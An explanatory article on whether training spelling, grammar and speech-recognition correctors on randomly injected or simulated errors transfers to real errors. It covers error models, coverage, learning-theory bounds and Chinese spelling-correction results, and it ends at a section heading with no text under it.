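# Training on simulated errors versus random perturbations: does synthetic data transfer to real errors?

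## What are random, simulated and real errors, and how is each produced?

Error correction is the task of taking material that contains mistakes, such as an essay, a speech transcript or a computer program, and returning it without them. Most current systems learn the task from examples that pair a faulty text with its corrected version. These examples are scarce because somebody has to find and mark every mistake by hand. According to the survey *Grammatical Error Correction* (2022), the largest good public collections for grammar contain only about 50,000 sentence pairs. Correct text is easy to get, so researchers damage it and use the damaged copy and the original as a training pair. The damage can be arbitrary, or it can imitate the mistakes that people and machines make. It is not obvious in advance which kind better prepares a system for mistakes it has not seen.

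Take the sentence "I thought that was right." It can go wrong in at least four ways:

| Faulty version | Where the mistake comes from |
|---|---|
| I thoxght that was right. | Random typo: a program replaced one letter with another, drawn blindly |
| I thought that was write. | Confusion-set replacement: a program swapped a word for one from a list of words that people mix up |
| I fought that was right. | Simulated speech-recognition error: a synthetic voice read the sentence aloud and a recogniser misheard it |
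| I though that was right. | Real error: a learner of English wrote it |

*Spelling Error Correction Using a Nested RNN Model and Pseudo Training Data* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2018) includes the last version among its test cases; the other three were made up for illustration. A dictionary check is enough to catch "thoxght", but a program has to use the rest of the sentence to catch "though", because it is a correctly spelled word in the wrong place. A system could therefore become very good at correcting the first version without learning anything useful about the fourth.

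### The vocabulary

A *real error* is a mistake that a person or a model made in ordinary use. An *injected error* is a mistake that someone deliberately inserted into correct material. An injected error is a *random perturbation* if it was chosen without regard to how often real errors of that kind occur, and a *simulated error* if it was designed to match the kinds, frequencies or contexts of real errors.

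A *confusion set* is a list of items that people or machines easily mistake for one another, from which a program picks a replacement. Golding's *A Bayesian hybrid method for context-sensitive spelling correction* uses sets such as {desert, dessert} and {there, their, they're}. Such a list reflects the kinds of error that occur, but a uniform draw from it is still a random perturbation because it ignores how often each error occurs.

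An injection method can produce the right kinds of errors without matching their frequencies or contexts. For example, it may turn "thought" into "though", as writers do, but at a different rate or in different sentences. An *error model*, the probability of each wrong form given the right form and its context, describes all three. *Coverage* is a cruder measure, the share of real errors that an injection method can produce at all. Rei, Felice and colleagues (2017) point out in *Artificial Error Generation with Machine Translation and Syntactic Patterns* that an earlier generator, which handled five types of grammatical error, covered only 35.74% of the errors in the CoNLL 2014 training data, a standard collection of learner writing.

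An *edit pair* is a wrong form and its correction, such as "though" and "thought". The pair is *seen* if it occurs in the training data and *unseen* if not. A system can fix seen pairs from memory, so a good average score does not show whether it can fix unseen ones.

*Distribution shift* is any difference between the data a model is trained on and the data it meets in use, such as different topics, writers or errors, or fewer errors. The *base rate* is the share of cases in use that contain an error, and it is often lower than the share in the training data. *NeuSpell* (Jayanthi, Pruthi and Neubig, 2020) damaged about 20% of the words in its training text, while learners had misspelled 6.8% of the words in its largest real test set. *Spelling Correction with Denoising Transformer* (Kuznetsov and Urdiales, 2021) added an average of one typo per search query, although it cites estimates that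 users misspell 10 to 15% of web queries.

### What injected errors are for

A *corrector* takes faulty material and returns a corrected version. The errors in its training data must leave the original recoverable. *A context sensitive real-time Spell Checker with language adaptability* (2019) made two unrestricted letter edits per word, which turned "chest" into "chxwt", and a reader who sees only the result can do little more than guess the original. A common fault of correctors is *over-correction*, changing something that was already right. Kuznetsov and Urdiales worry about it a good deal because their corrector serves the search box of the software company HubSpot, where users often type rare names and unfinished words.

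A *detector* only determines whether, or where, material contains an error. Injection is well suited to training detectors because a program can compare the damaged copy with the original and label every word as right or wrong without human help. Rei and colleagues trained their detector for learner essays on a mix of these labels and human ones.

Injected errors also help train models whose task isn't to find mistakes. A model that translates, or judges whether a film review is favourable, should keep working when its input contains typos or misheard words. Peyghan, Soleimani Roudi and colleagues (2025), in *NON-INTRUSIVE AUTOMATIC SPEECH RECOGNITION REFINEMENT*, note that a speech recogniser's mistakes spread through any language processing that follows. To train such models, developers add errors to the input and leave the desired answer unchanged. The model then has to give the answer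 it would give for clean input, without having to correct the errors. Errors can also be added to test data. *MultiCoNER v2* (2023), a multilingual benchmark for picking out names in text, has keyboard slips, look-alike letters and similar typos in 30% of its test set.

### Human errors and model errors

People misspell words, break grammar rules and have written most recorded software bugs. Models mishear speech, put false statements into summaries and take wrong steps in reasoning. These errors can look alike even when their causes differ. *A Comprehensive Evaluation and Analysis Study for Chinese Spelling Check* (2023) cites a 2011 estimate that 83% of Chinese spelling errors involve characters that sound similar and 48% involve characters that look similar, with 35% involving both. Optical character recognition (OCR), software that reads text from images, also confuses characters that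 look similar. But existing collections of OCR errors mostly involve problems with covered strokes, shadows and surroundings, according to *Towards Real-World Writing Assistance* (2023), and shadows don't cause people to misspell words.

Recogniser errors are also easier to collect than human errors, because anyone who has the recogniser can run another million sentences through it and record its errors. Nobody can do that with people, and *A Robust Text Processing Technique Applied to Lexical Error Recovery* calls the characteristics of the human process "more elusive".

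Evidence about human errors may not hold for model errors, or vice versa, and evidence about one model's errors may not hold for another's. In *WIKI-EN-ASR-ADAPT*, Antonova (2023) ran the same synthetic speech through several speech recognisers. Most recognisers' outputs matched each other only about 20% of the time, and Quartznet's matched the others' only about 10% of the time. Quartznet tended to stay close to the sounds, while the Whisper models often replaced the spoken words with a common phrase.

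Whether an error counts as real or simulated can depend on which errors a system is meant to correct. When a speech recogniser wrongly transcribes a recording, the mistake is a real error for someone who wants to correct that recogniser's output. In *A Hybrid Approach to Automatic Corpus Generation for Chinese Spelling Check*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2018) collected such mistakes to imitate the misspellings of Chinese writers. For that purpose the same mistakes are simulated errors, and one has to check how closely they resemble human misspellings.

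### Seven ways of making errors

**Uniform random edits.** The simplest method requires only correct text, an alphabet and a random-number generator. In the version that Kuznetsov and Urdiales use as a baseline, insertion, deletion, substitution and a swap of neighbouring letters are equally likely, and so are all positions in the string. Inserted or substituted letters can be any upper- or lower-case letter of the English alphabet. A single edit to "thought" has a 1 in 28 chance of deleting the last letter (a 1 in 4 chance of a deletion, times a 1 in 7 chance of choosing the last position). It is just as likely to delete the first letter, although "hought" is a less common mistake than "though".

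The same idea can be applied to whole words. In *Controllable Data Synthesis Method for Grammatical Error Correction* (2019), a program draws a number from 1 to 100 for each word and leaves the word alone if the number exceeds the target error rate. Otherwise, it draws again to determine whether to delete the word, insert a random one before it or replace it.

Enough letter edits can turn any word into any other, but small design choices can exclude real errors. Jayanthi and colleagues, following earlier work, leave the first and last letters of a word unchanged in their random method and skip words of three letters or fewer. The method therefore can never produce "though" for "thought" or "teh" for "the". None of these schemes takes frequencies or context into account.

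**Confusion-set replacement** also requires a list of words that are easily confused. Golding mentions drawing these from dictionary words one typo apart, words that sound alike, and the page of commonly confused words at the back of a Random House dictionary, which supplied most of Golding's own sets. Grammar researchers have also used a spell checker to find words that it would suggest as replacements for one another. Jayanthi and colleagues use a similar resource, a lookup table of 109,000 real misspellings of 17,000 popular English words, and leave words outside the table unchanged.

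Random replacement can only produce errors that are on its list, so the kinds of error are as realistic as the list. But drawing uniformly from the list doesn't reproduce how often each error occurs. Yu, An and colleagues (2024) illustrate the difference in *Refining Corpora from a Model Calibration Perspective for Chinese Spelling Correction*. They collected the wrong characters that replaced each character in a corpus of simulated misspellings. They then took a second batch of sentences and replaced 10% of the characters, drawing uniformly from those same sets. Each character's most frequent misspelling accounted for 58.7% of all errors in the simulated corpus, compared with 13.8% in the uniform one. The uniform draw also ignores the sentence around a character.

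**Sampling from counted frequencies.** To get frequencies right, somebody has to count. Kuznetsov and Urdiales searched 94 million HubSpot queries for cases in which one user typed two nearly identical queries within a short time. They kept a pair if the two strings differed by a single edit and one was at least 15 times as popular as the other, and took the rarer one for the typo. That left 195,665 pairs:

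| Type of typo | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Substitution | 38.8% |
| Insertion | 32.7% |
| Deletion | 17.7% |
| Swap of neighbouring letters | 10.8% |

They also counted which letters replace which (often keyboard neighbours or letters that sound similar) and where in the string typos occur (more often towards the end). Their generator samples new typos according to these counts.

To avoid mistaking variant spellings of names for typos, the pair dropped every candidate made up entirely of known words. This also excluded errors such as "though" for "thought", so the tables omit typos that happen to produce another word.

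Errors generated from counts reflect context only as far as the counts include it. Jayanthi and colleagues count letter replacements together with up to three letters of context, using 20 million word pairs from search engine logs. Rei and colleagues do something similar for grammar, with up to one word of context on either side. From "We went shop on Saturday" and its correction, their program extracts a pattern that can turn "shopping" into "shop" between a past-tense verb and a preposition. They keep the 35,625 patterns that occur at least five times in learner essays.

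When there are no real errors to count, the chance of each error can be estimated from a dictionary. Li and colleagues work out how often two spellings stand for the same sound, and treat that as the chance that a writer will confuse them. This makes an error like "dicision" for "decision" likely. The estimated rate is still a guess at how often writers actually confuse those letters.

A **learned corrupter** uses a model instead of tables to produce errors. The model is a translation system trained on the sentence pairs normally used to train a corrector, but with the input and output swapped, so it learns to turn correct sentences into faulty ones. This is usually called back-translation, after a similar technique in machine translation. Given the same correct sentence, the translation system of Rei and colleagues changed "equal numbers" to "equals numbers", while their pattern method changed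 "boys and girls" to "boys an girls" and "20 years old" to "20 year old".

A neural corrupter can process the whole sentence before adding errors, so it is more likely to preserve context than a table of counts. However, it needs annotated pairs, which are scarce, and *Improving Grammatical Error Correction with Machine Translation Pairs* (2019) adds that its errors generally stay within the patterns of those pairs. How often each error appears depends on how the builders select the output. A corrupter that always returns the likeliest sentence repeats the common errors, while one that samples at random keeps some of the rare ones.

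Round-trip translation doesn't need the pairs. *Synthetic Data Generation for Grammatical Error Correction with Tagged Corruption Models* (2021) describes translating an English sentence into another language, such as German, and back, and using the clumsy result as the faulty version. The mistakes come from the translation program, and nothing in the procedure makes them resemble a learner's.

If the target errors come from a machine, one can run that machine to produce simulated errors. Antonova began with 4.5 million titles of English Wikipedia articles. One program predicted how to pronounce them, another synthesised the speech, and four recognisers transcribed it. "Aaron Wright", for example, became "errand right". Antonova then matched the titles to the transcripts piece by piece, which yielded 26 million pairs of phrases with a count for each. The recognisers transcribed "bantu" correctly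 9 times, as "band to" 10 times and as "ban to" 7 times. Finally, Antonova found the original phrases in Wikipedia paragraphs and replaced them with the misheard versions.

This needs a speech synthesiser and a recogniser, but no recordings or annotators. *A spelling correction model for end-to-end speech recognition* (2019) trains a corrector on a recogniser's mistakes because other ways of using plain text don't account for that recogniser's characteristic errors. The kinds and frequencies of error are the recogniser's own, at least on synthetic speech, which is usually cleaner than a voice in a noisy room. Antonova's data preserves context only in part, because the recognisers processed each title by itself and could not use neighbouring words as they would in a live transcript.

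Wang and colleagues did the same with images. Their program picks one or two characters from a newspaper sentence, draws each as a small picture, blurs a random patch of it and runs the OCR program Tesseract on the result. If Tesseract misreads the character, the wrong character goes into the sentence. For errors of sound, they ran a speech recogniser on about 140,000 recorded sentences instead of synthesising speech. They wanted misspellings that a person might make, so they discarded look-alikes whose strokes differ too much, transcripts of the wrong length and mishearings with a different syllable. The finished corpus contained 74 to 84% of the distinct edit pairs in three standard tests of human misspellings. However, its balance between errors of shape and errors of sound reflects how many sentences went through each tool, 40,000 apiece in the final corpus, not how often writers make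 each kind of error.

A swap meant to inject an error can instead produce another correct sentence. Yu and colleagues checked 300 sentences of this kind of simulated data by hand and found that 11.3% of the marked misspellings were not errors. A corrector that trains on these false errors learns to change text that was already correct. Any method that replaces one valid word or character with another carries this risk.

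Random letter changes are of little use for producing false statements, faulty reasoning and subtle bugs, but a language model can be asked to write them. For example, one can give a model a correct summary and tell it to change one fact so that the summary contradicts the article, and to mark the change. This requires a capable model, correct material and usually a list of error types. The errors tend to fit smoothly into the surrounding text, which random edits rarely do. They are limited to the types that the instruction names or that the model tends to produce, and there is no reason to expect their frequencies to match those of real errors unless somebody supplies counts.

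A model instructed to make an error starts with a correct statement and alters it, for instance by changing "profits rose" to "profits fell". Errors in ordinary use don't start that way and might look quite different, such as merging two quarters into one or reporting a forecast as a result. Someone still has to check that the inserted change is actually a mistake.

**Collecting the model's own errors.** Developers can also collect the errors a model makes instead of imitating errors. They run the model on material with known answers, a program or a person compares its outputs with those answers, and the wrong outputs become training data. An *on-policy error* is an error that a model in training makes in its own output. The survey *Grammatical Error Correction* describes grammar correctors whose builders used beam search, which keeps several high-scoring outputs instead of one, to gather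 the wrong corrections that the system tended to make.

Collecting a model's own errors requires an answer key or a reliable checker, which is easy to get for arithmetic and hard to get for summaries. If the builders sample outputs as they would in use, the kinds, frequencies and contexts of the errors can all be right for those inputs and that version of the model. Further training changes the model, so the collection becomes outdated. Errors collected from a different model are also real, but they are not on-policy, and the small overlap between Antonova's recognisers suggests that this can matter a lot.

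### How to score a corrector or detector

Suppose a text contains 20 errors. A corrector makes 16 changes, and 12 of them match the corrections of a human annotator. *Precision* is the share of its changes that are right, 12/16 = 0.75. *Recall* is the share of the errors that it fixed, 12/20 = 0.60. For a detector, the words it flags take the place of the changes. The F-score combines the two numbers:

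$$F_\beta = (1+\beta^2)\,\frac{P \times R}{\beta^2 P + R}$$

With β = 1 this is F1, which weights precision and recall equally: 2 × 0.45 / 1.35 = 0.67. With β = 0.5 it is F0.5, which gives precision more weight: 1.25 × 0.45 / 0.7875 = 0.71. A corrector that makes more changes to the same text, 25 in all with 15 of them right, has a precision of 0.60 and a recall of 0.75. Its F1 is also 0.67, but its F0.5 is only 0.63. Grammar researchers usually report F0.5 because they consider a missed error less harmful than a wrong correction. Golding had already remarked that false alarms irritate users. All these scores depend on the annotator, because an acceptable change counts as wrong if the annotator chose a different one.

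Accuracy, the share of all words that end up right, can be very misleading. In the main test set of Jayanthi and colleagues, learners had spelled about 93% of the words correctly, so a program that changes nothing would score about 93%. The researchers therefore also report the correction rate, the share of misspelled words that the program repairs.

Over-correction should be measured separately. Kuznetsov and Urdiales run their corrector on queries that are already correct and measure the share it alters, which is the *false positive rate*. The harm this does depends on the base rate, the share of inputs that contain errors. Suppose a corrector repairs 80% of faulty sentences and spoils 5% of correct ones. If 500 of 1,000 sentences are faulty, it repairs 400 and spoils 25, so 94% of the sentences it changes come out right. If only 100 are faulty, the same corrector repairs 80 and spoils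 45, and the figure falls to 64%.

Speech recognition has its own measure, the *word error rate*, which is the number of substituted, missing and added words divided by the number of words the speaker said. If the speaker says "I thought that was right" and the transcript reads "I fought that right", one word is substituted and one is missing, so the rate is 2/5, or 40%. Added words can push the rate above 100%. One of Antonova's recognisers turned "ammothea ovatoides" into "amid the overtodes", with two substitutions and one addition for two spoken words, a rate of 150%. Across all the Wikipedia titles, the recognisers had word error rates between 69% and 94%, far worse than on everyday speech, because so many titles are rare names.

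## Why should the distribution of training errors matter?

A reader correcting "I though that was right" has two kinds of evidence. The rest of the sentence suggests words that could come second, such as "think", "thought" or "knew". The written word "though" suggests that the writer meant "thought", even if "think" may fit the sentence just as well, because dropping one letter turns "thought" into "though", and no error that small does the same to "think" or "knew".

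*A Spelling Correction Program Based on a Noisy Channel Model* (Kernighan, Church and Gale, 1990) applied this reasoning to spelling. *Probability scoring for spelling correction* (Church and Gale, 1991) describes CORRECT, a program that took words the Unix spell checker had rejected, proposed corrections and sorted them by probability. Church and Gale assumed that the typist knows the right word and that noise is added on the way to the keyboard, hence the name "noisy channel".

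### Splitting a correction into two probabilities

Let $y$ be the word on the page, $x$ a word that the writer may have meant, and $c$ the rest of the sentence. By Bayes' rule,

$$P(x \mid y, c) = \frac{P(x \mid c)\, P(y \mid x, c)}{P(y \mid c)}$$

The denominator is the same for every candidate $x$, so it has no effect on which candidate wins:

$$P(x \mid y, c) \;\propto\; P(x \mid c) \times P(y \mid x, c)$$

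The first factor is a *language model*, the probability of a word given its context. The second is the error model. The candidates always include $y$ itself, and if $y$ scores highest, the corrector should leave the word unchanged.

CORRECT multiplied two separate estimates, so one could in principle replace its error model and keep everything else. Neural correctors don't have a separate error model to replace. In *Rethinking Masked Language Modeling for Chinese Spelling Correction*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) apply the same formula to correctors built on BERT, a network trained to fill in hidden words. They point out that training on faulty and corrected sentences fits both factors at once, in a single set of weights.

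Those weights then reflect whatever error model produced the training data. Given unlimited data, a sufficiently flexible network minimises its training loss when its outputs equal the training data's probability of each answer given the input (Bishop, 1995, *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*). If a program inserted the errors, the chance that "though" stands for "thought" depends on how often the program made that swap, and the network's best output is the formula above with the program's error model in place of the writers'. Real networks only approximate this, but more training on the same kind of data moves them towards the program's error model rather than the writers'.

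The size of the distortion is easy to work out. The odds that the writer meant $x$ and not $y$ are

$$\frac{P(x \mid c)}{P(y \mid c)} \times \frac{P(y \text{ written} \mid x \text{ meant})}{P(y \text{ written} \mid y \text{ meant})}$$

If the program makes a slip ten times as often as people do, the trained corrector's odds are about ten times too high.

### A worked example

Yu and colleagues turn these odds into a confidence, which they use to explain a difference in over-correction between their own correctors. Suppose that a character $y$ may be right or may be a slip for $x$. The confidence in changing it to $x$ is

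$$\frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{P(y)}{P(x)} \times \dfrac{P(y \text{ written} \mid y \text{ meant})}{P(y \text{ written} \mid x \text{ meant})}}$$

where $P(x)$ and $P(y)$ measure how well each character fits the context.

Suppose a program replaces 10% of all characters, so it leaves $y$ unchanged 90% of the time. Suppose $x$ fits the context 20 times better than $y$, and $y$ is the most common wrong form of $x$. If $y$ accounts for 13.8% of the replacements of $x$, the share Yu and colleagues found under uniform replacement, the program writes $y$ for $x$ with probability 0.10 × 0.138 = 0.0138. The confidence that $x$ is correct is then 1 / (1 + 0.05 × 0.9/0.0138), or about 23%. At the 58.7% share in their simulated errors, the probability is 0.0587 and the confidence is about 57%.

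A corrector that picks the likelier character keeps $y$ in the first case and changes it to $x$ in the second, even though both correctors are given the same sentence and use the same language model. The first changes $y$ only if $x$ fits at least 65 times better, while the second needs $x$ to fit only slightly more than 15 times better.

The 10% and the factor of 20 are assumptions, and the two shares are averages over whole corpora, so the figures illustrate the mechanism and don't describe any particular character. The example also doesn't show that the second corrector is wrong. If real writers who get $x$ wrong also write $y$ in 58.7% of cases, then 57% is the correct confidence, and the first corrector leaves a probable error in place. The change is an over-correction only if real errors are less concentrated than the simulated ones. At these rates, the change is more likely to be right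 than wrong if $y$ makes up more than 45% of real errors on $x$.

The overall rate of errors matters as well, and 10% is high. The statistics that Wu and colleagues give for their test sets of real Chinese misspellings imply that writers got roughly 1.4 to 2.2% of the characters wrong, and about half of those sentences contain an error, which is probably more than in everyday text. The table repeats the calculation with a rate of 2%:

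| Characters replaced | Share of $x$'s errors that are $y$ | Confidence in changing $y$ to $x$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 13.8% | 23% |
| 10% | 58.7% | 57% |
| 2% | 13.8% | 5% |
| 2% | 58.7% | 19% |

So even if a program copies the pattern of real errors perfectly, inserting them five times as often as people make them could produce a corrector that makes this change when it shouldn't.

The formula leaves out other candidates, and including them could only lower the confidence. It also assumes the rest of the sentence is correct. With 10% of characters replaced, a 30-character sentence contains about three errors, so the context is less reliable than the formula implies.

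Accurate slip frequencies matter when the context leaves room for doubt, but in many cases it doesn't. If $y$ doesn't fit the context at all, $P(y)$ is close to zero. If $x$ is also the only good replacement, the confidence is close to 1 under any error model that allows the slip. For example, "I thoxght that was right" can be repaired without accurate slip frequencies.

### Coverage, frequency and context

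Injected errors can differ from real ones in three ways, and each has a different effect on the formula.

When coverage is poor, the injected data gives some real errors a probability of zero. The formula then rules out the right correction, however well it fits the sentence. For example, Jayanthi and colleagues' random method cannot turn "thought" into "though", so an ideal corrector trained only on its output would never correct "though" to "thought". An actual network may still do so because of what it learned from similar words or from its earlier training on ordinary text, even though the injected data contains no examples of that correction.

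The frequency of each error in the training data affects which correction a model prefers when several fit the context. Yu and colleagues give a Chinese sentence in which a waiter says "bite 30 yuan". The original character meant "want", but "charge" fits equally well, and the confusion sets of both characters include "bite". If a program generates errors by drawing uniformly from the confusion sets, training favors the character with the shorter set, because each entry in a shorter set gets a larger share of that character's errors. The length of a confusion set is a poor guide to which character the writer is likely to have meant.

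Third, real errors depend on context. People write "of" for "have" after "could" or "should", where the two sound alike, but almost never in "I have a dog". A program that makes this swap at the same average rate everywhere will make it too rarely after "could" and "should" and too often elsewhere.

Writers probably notice errors that make a sentence nonsensical more often than errors that read smoothly, so the errors that remain tend to fit their context. One real error collected by Wu and colleagues confuses two similar Chinese expressions, "be sure to" and "be sure not to", in advice about a faulty engine. The resulting sentence recommends taking the engine apart blindly. It is grammatical, and a BERT corrector left it unchanged. A random character in the same place would nearly always have produced gibberish. A model trained only on gibberish can score well by flagging anything that looks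 odd, but that strategy would miss the error in the engine advice.

### What coverage can guarantee

Random letter edits cover a wide range of errors if one allows enough of them. Learning theory partly supports the argument that, with enough data, these edits will suffice because every real error will eventually appear.

The *support* of a distribution is roughly the set of cases it can produce. The *support condition* requires the training distribution to be able to produce every case that the real one can. Odunlami, Riedlinger and Gottschalk (2026), in *When Does Training on synthetic data provably work?*, study this condition for classifiers that choose between two labels, such as a detector that labels a word right or wrong. They prove that if the condition holds and no real case is too much rarer in the synthetic data than in reality, the error on real data falls at the same rate as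 in ordinary training, up to a constant factor.

That constant can be large. If one kind of mistake makes up 5% of real errors and 0.05% of injected ones, a synthetic training set must be about 100 times as large as a real one to contain it equally often. Turning "right" into "write" takes at least four specific letter edits, so a program that edits letters at random will hardly ever produce this error.

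If the condition fails, the guarantee fails completely. Odunlami and colleagues show that a sufficiently flexible class of models then contains a classifier that is nearly perfect on the synthetic data and nearly as bad as possible on the real cases that the synthetic data misses. This holds even if synthetic and real examples are extremely close. No amount of synthetic data can distinguish this classifier from a good one, because the two differ only on cases that the synthetic data never contains. Validation on held-out synthetic data, the usual check, therefore cannot measure performance on those cases.

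Odunlami and colleagues showed that a network can have low error on generated images and high error on photographs by deliberately training one that did. They used four image generators to produce 32,200 copies of photographs of bears and big cats, then trained a network on correctly labelled copies and deliberately mislabelled photographs. The most extreme result was an error of at most 0.5% on the generated images and 99.25% on the photographs. They acknowledge that nobody would train a network like this by accident. When they trained 90 ordinary architectures on generated images alone, those with lower error on generated images generally had lower error on photographs too, with an $r^2$ of up to 0.92 for one generator.

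They also prove a result for models whose output cannot change abruptly between similar inputs. If the true labels don't change abruptly either, the extra error on real data is at most the probability that a real case isn't similar enough to the synthetic ones. This gives some reason to hope that a corrector trained on "thoght" will cope with "thougt". There is less reason for hope with "though", which is just as similar in spelling but is often the right word.

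These theorems assume that a given input has the same label probabilities in both distributions, which can fail in error correction. In the table above, the same character in the same sentence is an error in 57% of cases under one error model and in 19% under another. A corrector trained on data from the first error model will converge on 57%, however much data it gets and however complete the coverage is. Coverage is therefore enough where the context determines the answer, but elsewhere the training data also needs the right error frequencies. The theorems also assume that a model's outputs don't affect its later inputs, whereas a model that builds on its own earlier output can produce cases that its training data lacks.

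### A bound on the error after a shift

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, don't require identical labels or full coverage. They ask how much worse a classifier can do when it moves from a source distribution $S$, here the injected errors, to a target distribution $T$, the real ones. Leaving out a term for the limited size of the samples, their bound is

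$$\varepsilon_T(h) \le \varepsilon_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\, d_{H\Delta H}(S,T) + \lambda$$

Here $\varepsilon_S(h)$ and $\varepsilon_T(h)$ are the error rates of a classifier $h$ on injected and real errors, and $H$ is the class of models that training picks $h$ from. $\lambda$ is the smallest sum of the two error rates that any single model in $H$ achieves. If the same input often needs different answers in the two settings, no model does well on both, and $\lambda$ is large.

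The middle term measures the distance between the distributions:

$$d_{H\Delta H}(S,T) = 2 \sup_{h,h' \in H} \left|\, P_S[h \ne h'] - P_T[h \ne h'] \,\right|$$

The distance is based on how often two models from $H$ disagree with each other on injected errors and how often they disagree on real ones. It is twice the largest gap between these two rates across all pairs of models in $H$. Differences between injected and real text that no model in $H$ can detect don't count.

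If a detector's error on injected data is 3%, half the distance is 0.4 and $\lambda$ is 0.02, the bound guarantees only that its error on real data is at most 45%. Its actual error might be 4%. The bound is this loose because the distance depends on the worst pair of models in the class, including models that training would never produce. If the class is flexible enough to tell injected text from real text perfectly, half the distance reaches 1 and the bound exceeds 100%, so it is uninformative. Large networks are nearly this flexible. Odunlami and colleagues trained a network that separated photographs from generated images almost perfectly, even though ordinary classifiers' errors on the two kinds of image were strongly related.

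The distance is also symmetric, so an injection method that produces all real errors plus many that nobody makes can be as "far" from reality as one that misses half the real errors, even though missing real errors is usually worse for a learner. Finally, $\lambda$ involves the error on real data, so estimating it requires labelled real errors. The bound is best understood as a list of what can go wrong. It can't be used to rank two methods, because the method with the worse guarantee may well do better in practice.

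### Why unrealistic noise can help

Everything so far favours realistic errors, or at least doesn't count against them. A good argument on the other side starts from the observation that noise can improve a network even when it doesn't resemble anything the network will encounter.

Bishop considers a network with numerical inputs. At each training step, one adds a little random noise to the inputs and keeps the desired output unchanged. The noise averages zero, and the noise on one input is unrelated to the noise on the others. Bishop expands the network's output around the clean input. The first-order effects of the noise cancel on average, and what remains is proportional to the variance of the noise, $\eta^2$. For squared error, training with noise then amounts to minimising

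$$E + \eta^2 \cdot \frac{1}{2} \int \sum_k \sum_i \left( \frac{\partial f_k}{\partial u_i} \right)^2 p(u)\, du$$

where $E$ is the ordinary training error, $u_i$ are the inputs and $f_k$ the outputs. The second term penalises a network whose outputs change sharply when an input changes slightly. Such a penalty is a form of *regularisation*, a restriction that keeps a model from fitting accidental details of its training examples. Reed, Marks and Oh (1992), in *An Equivalence between Sigmoidal Gain Scaling and Training with Noisy (Jittered) Input*, describe the effect as blurring: the network learns the original target function smeared out by the noise. They add that this takes many more training presentations, because the noise has to average out.

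This argument does not require the noise to be realistic, but for text it is more of an analogy than a proof. Bishop's theorem holds for small noise, and replacing a word can change a network's input substantially. The theorem is also easier to apply to a translator or a film-review classifier, which should give the same answer with or without a typo, than to a corrector, which has to react to a one-letter difference if that letter separates "though" from "thought".

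A second argument applies to text directly. Suppose a program replaces 10% of characters with others drawn uniformly from a vocabulary of 5,000. Every wrong character is then equally likely to stand for any original, so the error model doesn't help choose between corrections, and the network has to rely entirely on context. The network should also make few changes. The chance of any particular replacement is 0.1/5,000, so by the formula of Yu and colleagues it changes $y$ to $x$ only if $x$ fits the context 45,000 times better. It would leave most plausible-looking errors alone, but it would rarely damage a correct sentence.

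Wu and colleagues go further. During training, they replace 20% of the correct characters with a special mask symbol, and the network has to restore the originals from context. This trains the language model without teaching the network anything false about how people misspell, since the symbol never occurs in ordinary text. Wu and colleagues argue that confusion sets are misleading in this respect, because so many of the resulting errors are ones that people wouldn't make.

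One of their comparisons supports this explanation. On real misspellings in three kinds of text, masking raised the average F1 from 46.6 to 51.3. When they masked with the symbol that normally stands for an unknown character, F1 fell to 43.8. Both symbols force the network to use the context, but unknown characters also occur in ordinary text, and Wu and colleagues think the network had learned to treat them as probable errors. If they are right, it doesn't matter how unrealistic a perturbation is, as long as it can't be confused with anything in real input.

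### What each account predicts

The accounts are compatible, since a network can become smoother and absorb the wrong error model at the same time. But they lead to different expectations about experiments:

| Account | What one should find if it is the main effect | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Absorbed error model | Simulated errors beat random ones when the context leaves room for doubt; the gain shrinks or reverses when the real errors come from other writers or another machine; higher injection rates cause more over-correction | Changing the frequencies of injected errors makes no difference |
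| Support condition | Broad random errors catch up as the data grows; narrow methods stop improving and fail on errors that they cannot produce | A narrow method does equally well on errors outside its coverage |
| Distance between distributions | Transfer improves as injected errors become harder to tell apart from real ones | Easily recognised injected errors transfer just as well |
| Regularisation and reliance on context | Unrealistic noise beats no noise, and the gain extends to unseen edit pairs | The gain is limited to errors that resemble the noise |

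An average score on one test set can't separate these explanations. If training on simulated errors gives a higher score, the reason may be more realistic error frequencies, or that more of the test's edit pairs appeared in training, so seen and unseen pairs need separate scores. The number of training sentences must be equal, or the comparison must be repeated at several sizes, because under the support condition training on random errors can catch up with enough data. The injection rate must also be equal because, by the calculation above, a difference in rate alone could change how often a corrector spoils correct text.

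## Do simulated errors train better spelling and grammar correctors than random ones?

The cleanest comparison comes from Chinese spelling. Yu and colleagues trained two correctors on nearly the same kinds of error, but at different frequencies and in different contexts. One trained on 271,000 sentences with simulated errors, which Wang and colleagues had made using character and speech recognition. To make random errors for the other, Yu and colleagues took the same number of sentences and replaced 10% of the characters, drawing the replacements uniformly from confusion sets they built from the simulated errors.

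Both methods can therefore produce the same edit pairs, so coverage can't explain much of the result. The two corpora may still contain different sentences, and the random one probably has a higher error rate. Wang and colleagues' OCR program altered only one or two characters per sentence, while replacing 10% of the characters in a 40-character sentence alters four.

Yu and colleagues built both correctors on BERT and tested them on SIGHAN 13, 14 and 15. These are the test sets of the 2013, 2014 and 2015 spelling competitions at SIGHAN, a workshop on Chinese language processing. The texts in SIGHAN 13 are mostly formal, and those in the other two are informal. All figures are percentages:

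| Test | Training errors | Precision | Recall | F1 | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIGHAN 13 | Random | 99.1 | 54.7 | 70.5 | 17.2 |
| SIGHAN 13 | Simulated | 98.4 | 71.3 | 82.7 | 37.9 |
| SIGHAN 14 | Random | 77.2 | 39.0 | 51.9 | 11.1 |
| SIGHAN 14 | Simulated | 79.7 | 72.7 | 76.1 | 17.7 |
| SIGHAN 15 | Random | 87.3 | 50.7 | 64.2 | 7.2 |
| SIGHAN 15 | Simulated | 83.5 | 77.3 | 80.3 | 14.9 |

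Simulated errors raised F1 by 12 to 24 points, almost entirely through better recall. They also led the corrector to spoil more correct sentences.

On SIGHAN 13, the corrector trained on simulated errors may do better only because it makes more changes. The corrector trained on random errors has high enough precision there that lowering its confidence threshold might produce the same gain. This explanation fits SIGHAN 14 poorly, because simulated errors improved both precision and recall, and making more changes normally lowers precision. Some of the F1 gain could still come from edit pairs that occur in both the simulated data and the tests.

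### The price in over-correction

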